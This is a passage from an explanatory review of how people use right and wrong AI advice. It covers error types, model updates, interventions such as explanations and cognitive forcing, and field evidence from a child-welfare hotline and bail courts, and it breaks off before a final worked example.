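Recruiters using the better AI would have been right in about 85% of cases if they had accepted every recommendation. They were right in only 74.4%, so they must have overridden right advice far more often than wrong advice, by a margin of more than 10% of all cases. They may well have paid less attention, but most of their shortfall came from rejecting good recommendations, so the scores don't show that the better AI misled people more.

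### False alarms and misses

Two AIs with the same error rate can have different effects if one raises more false alarms and the other misses more cases. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Stall Catchers, a website where volunteers help Alzheimer's research by judging whether blood is flowing or stalled in videos of mouse brains. The volunteers worked first alone and then with one of three simulated AIs, which were equally accurate but differed in their mix of false alarms and misses.

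The volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones, so they could easily reject the AI's false alarms. An AI that missed few stalls but raised more false alarms therefore suited them well and improved their accuracy. The effect of advice also depended on skill. Novices improved but did not match the AI, while volunteers about as accurate as the AI varied most in whether its advice helped or hurt them.

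An invented example shows why the match matters. Of 1,000 vessels, half are flowing and half are stalled. Working alone, people classify 90% of the flowing vessels and 60% of the stalled ones correctly. The AI gets 200 of the 1,000 wrong. Unless noted otherwise, when the AI's advice contradicts them, people accept it a third of the time if it is right and a quarter of the time if it is wrong.

| The AI's 200 errors | Decisions rescued | Decisions spoiled | Net gain |
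|---|---|---|---|
| All misses | 57 | 30 | 27 |
| All false alarms | 77 | 45 | 32 |
| All false alarms, and people accept only a tenth of them when they know better | 77 | 18 | 59 |

If the AI's only errors are false alarms, it is right about every stalled vessel, where people need the most help. But people have more right answers on flowing vessels that false alarms could lead them to change, so the advantage is small unless they reject most of the false alarms.

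It is less clear whether people generally notice one kind of error more easily. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI that evaluates teaching videos, experts caught 51% of planted false positives and 40% of planted false negatives. A false positive may give people something specific to check. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* found no evidence that the type of error affected how willingly people followed an AI. Its participants were not medical experts, and neither kind of error had worse consequences in its simulated medical task.

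One kind of error can also affect how people treat the AI's other output. Dixon and colleagues (2007) compared an alarm system prone to misses with one prone to false alarms, each right 60% of the time. The misses changed how people responded when the system was silent, while the false alarms changed their responses to both alarms and silence.

#### Rare conditions

When one outcome is rare, how often an AI is right overall can be very different from how often a particular answer is right. Suppose an AI that screens for breast cancer detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, and 1% of the women screened have cancer. The AI is right about 90% of the time overall, but only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. Its negative results are right more than 99% of the time. Someone who knows only the 90% figure will trust positive results far too much.

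People often make this mistake, which psychologists call *base rate neglect*. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* tested what happens when the AI also overestimates how common a rare condition is. In an online experiment, 46 people judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the AI was trained on equal numbers of each disease, and the other on data with too many dengue cases (*class imbalance*). People became better at judging when to rely on the balanced version, but the unbalanced version disrupted this improvement. Its bias and people's neglect of base rates also reinforced each other.

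### When an update changes which cases the AI gets wrong

People who use an AI regularly can learn where it tends to fail. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes how an update can make this knowledge misleading. In its example, a doctor uses an AI that predicts which patients will return to hospital, and has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may now accept wrong advice for them.

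Suppose an update to the AI in the running example reduces its errors from 200 to 150. The update fixes 100 of the old errors but adds 50 new ones, on a kind of case where the AI had always been right and people had accepted all its advice.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Decisions rescued | 80 | 78 |
| Decisions spoiled by old errors | 30 | 15 |
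| Decisions spoiled by new errors | 0 | 35 |
| Final accuracy | 73% | 70.8% |

On the 50 newly wrong cases, people lose all 35 that they would have got right alone, as well as 15 rescues. On the 100 cases that the update fixed, they still treat the advice with their old caution and gain only 13 rescues.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with an online game in which workers inspected objects for defects. The AI was right 80% of the time and failed on objects with certain features, such as blue squares. Players could accept its answer or use a tool that always gave the right one but earned them nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Accepting every answer would therefore break even on average, so players had to learn where the AI failed in order to make money.

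Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced new ones, they did worse than players whose AI had not improved, because they had to learn the AI's weaknesses again. Players saw the result of each decision straight away, but doctors may never learn that the advice was wrong, so adjusting could take them much longer.

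Bansal and colleagues propose a way to measure this problem before releasing an update:

**compatibility score = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right**

The update in the running example has a compatibility score of 750 / 800, or 94%. Bansal and colleagues also trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. The new models performed better, but their compatibility scores were between 40% and 76%. The 40% score is hard to interpret. A model that loses 60% of the old model's right answers can be more accurate only if the old model was right less than 62.5% of the time. But Bansal and colleagues measured performance by how well a model ranks cases by risk, which can improve while the share of right answers falls.

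Developers can reduce the number of new errors by adding a penalty to the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

new loss = usual loss + λ × loss on cases that the old version got right

A larger λ makes the new version more compatible. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, developers could make an update somewhat more compatible with little loss of performance, but making it highly compatible reduced performance more.

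It also helps if the AI's errors are easy to learn. The same researchers found in *Beyond Accuracy* that how easily people learn them depends on how simple the AI's weak spots are to describe and how consistently it fails there. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, they argue that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss of accuracy.

### When the person and the AI use the same evidence

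The benefit of advice also depends on how much the AI knows that the person doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Amin and colleagues, divides the effect of advice into two parts:

**improvement from advice = value of the AI's new information − behavioural penalty**

The value of the new information is how much a perfectly rational person could improve their decisions by adding the advice to what they already know. The behavioural penalty is how much worse people do than this rational person because they use the advice badly. If the penalty is larger than the value, the advice makes people's decisions worse.

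How much an AI's agreement supports a doctor's diagnosis depends on whether the AI adds independent evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and raise false alarms for 1% of healthy people. If the doctor suspects the disease before seeing the AI's answer, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If the AI then suspects it too, based on independent evidence, the probability rises to 83%. But if the AI saw only what the doctor saw and always reached the same conclusion, the probability would stay at 6.5%.

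A doctor who took the AI's answer as independent in that case would be counting the same evidence twice, like the radiologist with the faint shadow. Amin and colleagues call this mistake *correlation neglect* and study it in a model where people estimate a number. *Overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. *Precision*, τ, measures how informative a source is, with τ₀ for what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for the person's evidence and τ_A for the AI's. The average squared errors are:

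person alone = 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone = 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

person with AI = 1 / T + 2λτ_A / T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The last term is the penalty for overlap, and it is zero if the AI's evidence is entirely new to the person. The next table shows errors for τ₀ = τ_H = 1 and an overlap of two thirds.

| AI precision, τ_A | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
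| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.667 | Person alone |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.500 | Person with AI |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.456 | 0.417 | AI alone |

With these values, advice makes people worse if the AI's precision is below 0.67. Between 0.67 and 1.11, the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. Above 1.11, advice still helps the person, but the AI alone does better than the two together.

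The overlap determines which of these ranges exist. If it is below one half, advice helps however weak the AI is. If it is above three quarters (for these values of τ₀ and τ_H), the team is never the best option, and either the person alone or the AI alone does better. Amin and colleagues argue that better models will mostly leave the overlap unchanged as long as they draw on the same sources, such as text from the web.

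They also conclude that the AI alone will eventually be best if AI keeps improving and people keep making the same mistake. But in their model, the AI's precision cannot exceed what its sources contain, so it may never reach the threshold if a doctor learns important things at the bedside that nobody records. They also assume that people know exactly how accurate the AI is, whereas the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI too little weight.

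### How much a team can gain

Shared errors also limit how much a team can outperform its better member. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) try to calculate that limit in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (A different group separated reliance loss from discrimination loss.) They consider methods that combine a person's answer with an AI's using how confident each is. They conclude that no such method can beat the better partner if the partners' errors are correlated above a certain threshold. When the correlation is high, the partners rarely disagree, and when they do, both tend to be unsure.

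The general idea is sound, but the correlation threshold is not reliable enough to use. Guo, Wu and Yiu say it roughly equals the partners' accuracy if they are equally accurate and only slightly better than chance. For two partners who are each 80% accurate, their full formula gives a threshold of 3.2, although a correlation can't exceed 1. They also contradict themselves by giving a threshold of 0.8 for 80% accuracy and then saying that nearly perfect partners need a correlation close to zero. The results don't cover discussions in which people and AI reach new answers together.

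A low correlation doesn't ensure that a team will do well, either. In the running example, the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's is only 0.09, but the team is seven points less accurate than the AI alone.

A simpler limit follows from the outcome table. When a person chooses between their own answer and the AI's, they can beat the AI only by overriding it on cases where it is wrong and they are right. These are also the only cases where wrong advice can spoil a decision. The same quantity therefore limits both the improvement over the AI and the total harm:

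**greatest possible improvement over the AI = greatest possible total harm = (1 − p) × unaided accuracy where the AI is wrong**

In the running example, this is 0.2 × 60%, or 12 points. If the AI's error rate falls to 2% and people working alone would get half of those cases right, it is 1 point. Human review can then add very little to the AI's average accuracy, although that point may include the most serious cases.

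## What reduces the harm from wrong advice without losing the gain from right advice?

Most attempts to improve how people use AI advice make them more or less willing to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. A few seem to help people tell right advice from wrong advice, but the evidence comes from very few questions or from errors that are easy to see. Another approach has one person answer without seeing the AI's advice and a second person settle any disagreement between that answer and the AI's. This raises accuracy more reliably, but it also lets more of the AI's errors through.

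### A test with two sides

An intervention improves discrimination if it lowers people's acceptance of wrong advice more than their acceptance of right advice. The table shows three invented interventions in the running example, where right advice contradicts the person 240 times and wrong advice 120 times.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination, d′ | Final accuracy |
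|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 80 (33%) | 30 (25%) | 0.24 | 73.0% |
| People become more willing to accept advice | 120 (50%) | 48 (40%) | 0.24 | 75.2% |
| People become less willing to accept advice | 48 (20%) | 17 (14%) | 0.24 | 71.1% |
| People recognise more of the wrong advice | 80 (33%) | 12 (10%) | 0.85 | 74.8% |

Making people less willing to accept advice would look like a success in a study that measured only over-reliance, because they accept little more than half as much wrong advice as before. But they also miss 32 cases where right advice would have corrected their mistake, and their accuracy falls. Making people more willing to accept advice would look best in a study that measured only accuracy, even though wrong advice then turns 48 correct decisions into mistakes instead of 30.

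Equal percentage-point changes in how often people accept right and wrong advice don't have equal effects on accuracy. In the example, right advice contradicts people twice as often as wrong advice, so if acceptance of both falls by one point, people lose two correct decisions for every error they avoid. With the version of the AI that is wrong on only 5% of cases, they lose ten. Making people more sceptical of a very accurate AI will therefore usually lower their accuracy.

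### Explanations mostly make advice more persuasive

Designers often hope that explanations will expose bad advice because people will notice when the reasons make no sense. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* tested this by highlighting the words in a review that supported the AI's answer, or by giving a short argument for its answer to an LSAT question. Every group that worked with the AI also saw how confident it was. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the confidence alone and 88% when they also saw highlighted words.

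The explanations had effects that largely cancelled out. On beer reviews, as on the LSAT questions described earlier, they helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so the AI's mistakes may have been obvious enough to make participants wary of its advice.

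The researchers also tried an adaptive version, which highlighted evidence for both possible answers when the AI's confidence was below its median. For each kind of review, the less confident half contained seven of the AI's eight errors. People agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews in that half, so people had to work out the right answer as well as doubt the AI.

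Schemmer and colleagues found a more encouraging result when 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. With highlighted words, people accepted 39% of the right advice that contradicted them, compared with 30% without highlighting. Their acceptance of wrong advice rose from 28% to 31%, an increase that was not statistically significant. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people were not just relying on the AI more. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because acceptance of right advice rose about seven points more than acceptance of wrong advice, and that difference has a standard error of roughly six points if the two changes are independent.

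#### Agreement that proves nothing

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right on 75% of trials. Some people also saw two separate assessments, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the car's specifications. Others saw written explanations, or both the assessments and the explanations.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Right decisions |
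|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Advice and separate assessments | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Advice and an explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Advice, separate assessments and explanations | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

The study's main measure, which it calls appropriate reliance, is the share of final decisions that were right. Explanations significantly raised that share. But people with the fullest display scored higher than those with the simplest one because they followed more advice, right or wrong. If the AI had been worse than its users, following more of its advice could have lowered their accuracy.

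When the separate assessments agreed with each other, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 71% to 80%, but cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they could share mistakes.

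#### When an explanation can help

An explanation is more useful if it makes the answer easy to check. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. A route drawn through a maze would meet this condition, but a list of the words that influenced a model's assessment of a hotel review would not.

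Details that people can check may also help when the advice comes from a language model. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources or the explanation contradicted itself. A contradiction is a useful warning because it appears in the very answer people should doubt, but designers can't count on wrong answers to contain one.

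Explanations can also make one kind of recommendation more persuasive than another. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study of people screening entries to a competition for projects with social benefits. Written explanations made the screeners more likely to follow the AI, particularly when it recommended rejecting an entry. Combining results for both kinds of recommendation could hide this effect, which matters because a wrongly rejected entry may never be reviewed again.

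### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing* interrupts quick, automatic judgements so that people think a problem through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. With AI advice, it might mean making people wait for the advice or give their own answer before seeing it.

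In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analysed the choices of 199 online participants who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, with an explanation, and identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion in the ordinary way, and others had to use a forcing design. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to replace. We calculated the first row from the other two.

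| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced the harm from wrong advice from 41 points to 22, while the gain from right advice fell only from about 32 points to 27. The average barely changed because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. People also followed the wrong suggestion in 48% of cases instead of 64%. This is the pattern the two-sided test is designed to detect, although the size of the fall in the gain is uncertain and may be zero.

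People with cognitive forcing still did much worse than people with no AI on the meals with planted errors, even though these errors were well suited to this remedy. The AI always overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked one with far fewer, so a careful look at the plate could reveal the mistake.

The benefit was also smaller when success required choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement for it. When the AI was wrong, people did this 3% of the time with ordinary explanations, 9% with forcing and 18% without AI. On this stricter measure, the improvement from forcing was significant only among people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning that they enjoy mental effort. Their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%.

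Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Forcing can also discourage people from using good advice. The veterinary radiologists who had to answer before seeing the AI's findings, for example, hardly ever revised their answers.

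### Disclaimers, highlighting and hints

Bo and colleagues compared three ways of presenting advice from GPT-4o to 400 people. One added a sentence reminding people to verify the answer, and another highlighted words that the model had been unsure about when it wrote them. The last implied the answer without stating it. Everyone answered each question before seeing the advice, which the researchers made right half of the time. These are the results for the LSAT questions, counting only advice that contradicted the person's first answer:

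| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but people also seemed to accept right advice less often. Only with the disclaimer did people accept wrong advice less often and right advice more often, and it was the only change that significantly improved the appropriate reliance ratio (p = 0.04). None of the three significantly changed final accuracy.

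There are good reasons to doubt this result. It would be surprising if putting the same sentence on every answer helped people recognise the wrong ones, though it might have encouraged them to check more carefully. The experiment used only two LSAT questions, so the effect may depend on those questions. Bo and colleagues also tested the ratio 12 times across their two tasks, and this was the only significant improvement, so it could easily be due to chance.

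The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio when people estimated how many beans were in a jar. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day, so any benefit could fade. Implied answers, which left people to finish the AI's calculation, mostly made them ignore the advice more often. If any movement towards the advice counts as acceptance, they accepted 67% of good advice instead of 91%, and 57% of bad advice instead of 85%. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice relative to their first answer.

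### Showing or exaggerating the AI's confidence

An AI's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the AI is right, so advice given with 70% confidence is right 70% of the time. Unlike a fixed disclaimer, calibrated confidence can show people which recommendations to doubt more.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people who saw the AI's confidence followed its advice more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Questions from the AI that prompted people to think had a similar effect. Showing people the AI's past performance seemed to make them rely on it more even when it was wrong.

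Better-placed trust doesn't always lead to better decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites an experiment in which showing people the AI's confidence helped them judge when to trust it but was not enough to improve their joint decisions. As with the adaptive explanations, people who know the advice is doubtful may still not know the right answer.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether exaggerating the AI's confidence would help. Their "AI" advice was in fact the average judgement of earlier participants on questions such as which period a painting came from. They changed the confidence that people saw with a formula:

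**displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α·L + β)))**

L is the log-odds of the original confidence, which is 0 at 50% and grows as confidence rises. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the original confidence unchanged. Raising β to 1 changes a displayed 50% to 73% and 70% to 86%. Vodrahalli and colleagues built a model of how people respond to advice and used it to find the values of α and β that should produce the best final decisions.

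In a test on paintings and photographs of cities, British participants who saw the exaggerated figures were 5.2 points more accurate than those who saw the original ones. In an earlier American experiment, exaggeration helped most on the tasks where the advice was most accurate.

Vodrahalli and colleagues don't report how final accuracy changed separately for right and wrong advice. But the formula never changes the recommendation, and it adds confidence to wrong advice as well as right. Most likely, people became more willing to follow advice that was usually better than their own judgement. If so, we would expect each wrong recommendation to do more harm, particularly since the formula removes the low confidence figures that might have warned people.

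Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use. Their participants got no feedback on individual answers, so they had little chance to discover that the confidence figures were exaggerated. People who use a tool every day might notice and stop believing any of its confidence figures.

### Asking a second person instead of giving advice

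Berger and colleagues avoid the problem of judging advice by not showing it. Their hybrid confirmation tree works in three steps:

1. A person and the AI each answer the question without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers, also without seeing the AI's answer, and this settles the matter.

Berger and colleagues simulated the tree with unaided decisions from the ten datasets described earlier, using every possible pair of people for each case. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled improvement was 4.45 points.

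In the earlier comparison, this improvement combined a gain of about 10 points when the AI was right with a loss of about 12 points when it was wrong. Both changes come from how people resolve disagreements with the AI.

| When the person and the AI disagree | People with advice | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: the AI's answer becomes final | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: the AI's answer becomes final | 20% | 53% |

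If we treat these percentages as hit and false-alarm rates, the tree has a d′ of about 0.48, compared with 0.43 for people with advice, so it is barely better at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The main difference is the response bias, which falls from 0.63 to −0.31. People tend to defend their first answer, but the second person doesn't have one, so the AI's answer is chosen in far more of the disagreements.

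#### The tree in the running example

Suppose a second person in the running example is as accurate as the first, 70% where the AI is right and 60% where it is wrong, and their errors are independent of the first person's within each group. The table shows the number of right decisions.

| | Person alone | Person with advice | Tree | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (800 cases) | 560 | 640 | 728 | 800 |
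| AI wrong (200 cases) | 120 | 90 | 72 | 0 |
| All cases | 680 | 730 | 800 | 800 |
| Second opinions needed | 0 | 0 | 360 | 0 |

The tree matches the AI's accuracy and catches 72 of the AI's 200 errors. In another 80, the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, and nobody checks their answer. In the remaining 48, the first person is right but the second person sides with the AI.

#### When the trade is acceptable

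Compared with advice, the tree in this example gains 88 right decisions where the AI is right and loses 18 where it is wrong. The tree is the better choice unless each lost decision does more than 4.9 times as much harm as each gained decision does good. With the results from Berger and colleagues' datasets and an AI accuracy of 77%, the tree gains about 80 right decisions per 1,000 cases and loses about 27, which lowers the limit to about 2.9.

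Sorting photographs or reviews would usually fall well within these limits, because one mistake is about as bad as another. Cancer screening might not, because missing a cancer is far worse than ordering an unnecessary test. If the first reader suspects cancer and the AI doesn't, a second reader who sides with the AI could cause a cancer to be missed. A hospital could instead order further tests whenever either the first reader or the AI suspects cancer. This would catch more cancers but also send more healthy people for tests.

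The tree also depends on people being able to do the task. Berger and colleagues compared it with 16 versions of AI advice that came with explanations or related information, such as the AI's accuracy. The tree was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three were all on fake hotel reviews, where the second person could do little better than chance.

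#### What the second person costs

The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases on average, ranging from roughly 20% to 49% across datasets. A department with 1,000 cases would therefore need about 200 to 490 extra judgements. People with AI advice had no second human opinion, so some of the tree's advantage may come from the extra human work rather than keeping the judgements independent. A fairer test would give both methods the same amount of human time.

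Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people to settle disagreements between the first person and the AI. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, the least accurate third did 17 points better when a highly accurate second person settled these disagreements than when they worked with AI advice. When the second person also came from the least accurate third, the result was one point worse than with AI advice.

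The 17-point figure is probably too high, because Berger and colleagues used unaided decisions both to identify the most accurate people and to simulate the tree. A hospital that chose its best readers from past results should expect a smaller benefit because of regression to the mean.

### Which side each intervention moved

The percentages for used cars and meals cover all cases, while the others cover only cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer, so the sizes of the changes cannot be compared directly across all rows.

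| Intervention | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Most likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of beer reviews and LSAT answers (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*) | More | More | Greater willingness |
| Highlighted words in hotel reviews (Schemmer and colleagues) | 30% → 39% | 28% → 31% | Greater willingness, perhaps slightly better discrimination |
| Separate assessments and explanations for used cars (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) | 68% → 77% | 56% → 65% | Greater willingness |
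| Cognitive forcing with meals (Buçinca and colleagues) | About 72% → 67% | 64% → 48% | Better discrimination on visible errors |
| Disclaimer on LSAT advice (Bo and colleagues) | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | Perhaps better discrimination, but only two questions |
| Highlighted uncertainty on LSAT advice (Bo and colleagues) | 66% → 52% | 56% → 38% | Mostly less willingness |
| Implied answers on LSAT advice (Bo and colleagues) | 66% → 58% | 56% → 37% | Less willingness, perhaps better discrimination |
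| Confidence display (*Engaging with AI*) | More | Less | Better discrimination |
| Exaggerated confidence (Vodrahalli and colleagues) | Not reported | Not reported | Probably greater willingness |
| Hybrid confirmation tree instead of advice (Berger and colleagues) | 34% → 71% | 20% → 53% | More weight on the AI's answer, with similar discrimination |

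## What does the split show in systems already in use?

The benefit of right advice is much harder to separate from the harm of wrong advice in everyday use than in an experiment. The best evidence comes from courts and a child-welfare hotline, where staff followed risk scores only some of the time. In a randomised court trial that allows a rough split, the advice seems to have corrected about as many decisions as it made wrong.

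### Why field data are harder to split

Organisations often record a tool's advice, but they rarely know the right answer to every case or how people would have decided alone.

The decision often determines whether anyone learns the right answer, as with the detained defendants mentioned earlier, who have no chance to reoffend. Similarly, women whom doctors recall after a mammogram have further tests, but a cancer in a woman they don't recall may go unnoticed for years. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*.

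Leaving out the cases with unknown outcomes can give the wrong result. Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 100 defendants, and judges release the 40 who seem least dangerous. If 10 of them reoffend, the recommendation looks wrong 75% of the time. But if 30 of the 60 detained defendants would also have reoffended, it was wrong only 60% of the time.

Once a tool is in use, staff usually see its advice on every case, so unaided decisions are scarce. Researchers can look at decisions from before the tool was in use, but the cases and policies may have changed. It can also be unclear what counts as wrong advice. A score that puts the risk of re-arrest at 30% isn't wrong just because police arrest the person again.

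### A software fault at a child-welfare hotline

A fault in a working system can provide a comparison that would be unethical to set up on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied such a fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate.

In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that uses administrative records to give most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. The score reflects how likely a child is to be placed outside the home or to be the subject of another call. If the placement risk was 18 or higher, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

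The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the scores staff saw sometimes differed, usually only slightly, from the scores the model should have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the intended scores and compared them with the displayed ones. They excluded calls that staff had no discretion over, which left 11,802.

| Calls | Share that staff investigated |
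|---|---|
| Marked as mandatory | 66% |
| Marked as mandatory only because of an error | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, intended score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, intended score the same or lower | About 30% |
| Should have been marked as mandatory, before the tool | 58% |
| Should have been marked as mandatory, after the tool | 71% |

Staff considered more than the displayed score. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated about twice as often when the score underestimated the risk. More than half of those investigations led to services for the family, compared with 15% for the other calls in that range, so staff probably had good reason to be concerned.

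They seemed less likely to correct scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Even there, they investigated most of the calls the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, perhaps partly because declining required a supervisor's approval.

#### What the fault cannot show

The study can't show how much harm the wrong scores did, because nobody knows how staff would have handled the same calls without them. Calls with underestimated scores usually involved riskier families than other calls with the same displayed score. Staff might have investigated the underestimated calls more often even if they had never seen a score.

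De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that staff did use the tool, because their decisions matched its intended scores more closely after it was introduced. But staff investigated the highest-risk calls about equally often even when the displayed score was far too low. If the display had caused the whole rise from 58% to 71%, we would expect a smaller rise for the calls with scores that were far too low, so something else may have contributed.

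In this study, a "wrong" score is one that was miscalculated. A correctly calculated score can still poorly predict what happens to a child, and staff may find such errors harder to catch. Hotline staff could open the original records and see a family history that the tool had counted as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so newer staff might have missed more of its errors.

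People may also correct errors in one direction more than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human errors had made some recommended sentences too high or too low. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences.

### Judges who override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether judges improve on an algorithm when they override it. The study covered 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who handled 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one.

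Judges may override an algorithm because they disagree about who is risky, or because they want to release more or fewer people overall. To isolate the disagreement about risk, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores:

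**effect of discretion = misconduct rate among people the judge released − estimated misconduct rate among people the algorithm would have released**

Misconduct means a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. The algorithm would have released some people whom judges detained, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how those people would have behaved. Judges working similar shifts receive similar cases, more or less at random, so if one judge releases nearly everyone below a certain risk score, that judge's results show roughly how often all such defendants commit misconduct. The researchers fitted a line through the judges' release and misconduct rates, extended it to a release rate of 100%, and repeated this for a range of risk scores.

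The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The 90% figure hardly changed when the researchers used more cautious assumptions about the missing outcomes (at least 87%) or weighted misconduct by its cost to society (91%).

They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

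The better judges seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked, though they did not override it significantly more or less often than the others. The weaker judges gave too much weight to poor predictors, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

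These results compare judges with the algorithm alone, so they don't show whether its advice helped. A judge who does worse than the algorithm may still do better with its advice than without it. The results also show little about the harm from wrong advice. When a judge follows a wrong recommendation, the algorithm alone would usually have made the same mistake, so the error has little effect on the difference between them. The comparison also assumes that judges aim only to prevent misconduct, as the law in that city requires.

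Other studies show that recommendations influence judges, but they don't separate right recommendations from wrong ones. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the judges faced re-election. Misconduct rates barely changed, so following the algorithm more often did not noticeably improve the results.

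### Measuring the effect of advice when outcomes are missing

If a court randomizes when it shows a recommendation, researchers can measure the recommendation's effect on accuracy without knowing every outcome. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) develops a method for this and applies it to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin.

Judges there choose between cash bail, which requires the defendant to deposit money to be released, and a signature bond, which doesn't. In a random half of cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants using their age and criminal history. The method treats cash bail as right if the person would have committed misconduct on a signature bond, and as unnecessary otherwise. Nobody can observe what people who received cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

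An invented example with 1,000 defendants in each group shows how the method works:

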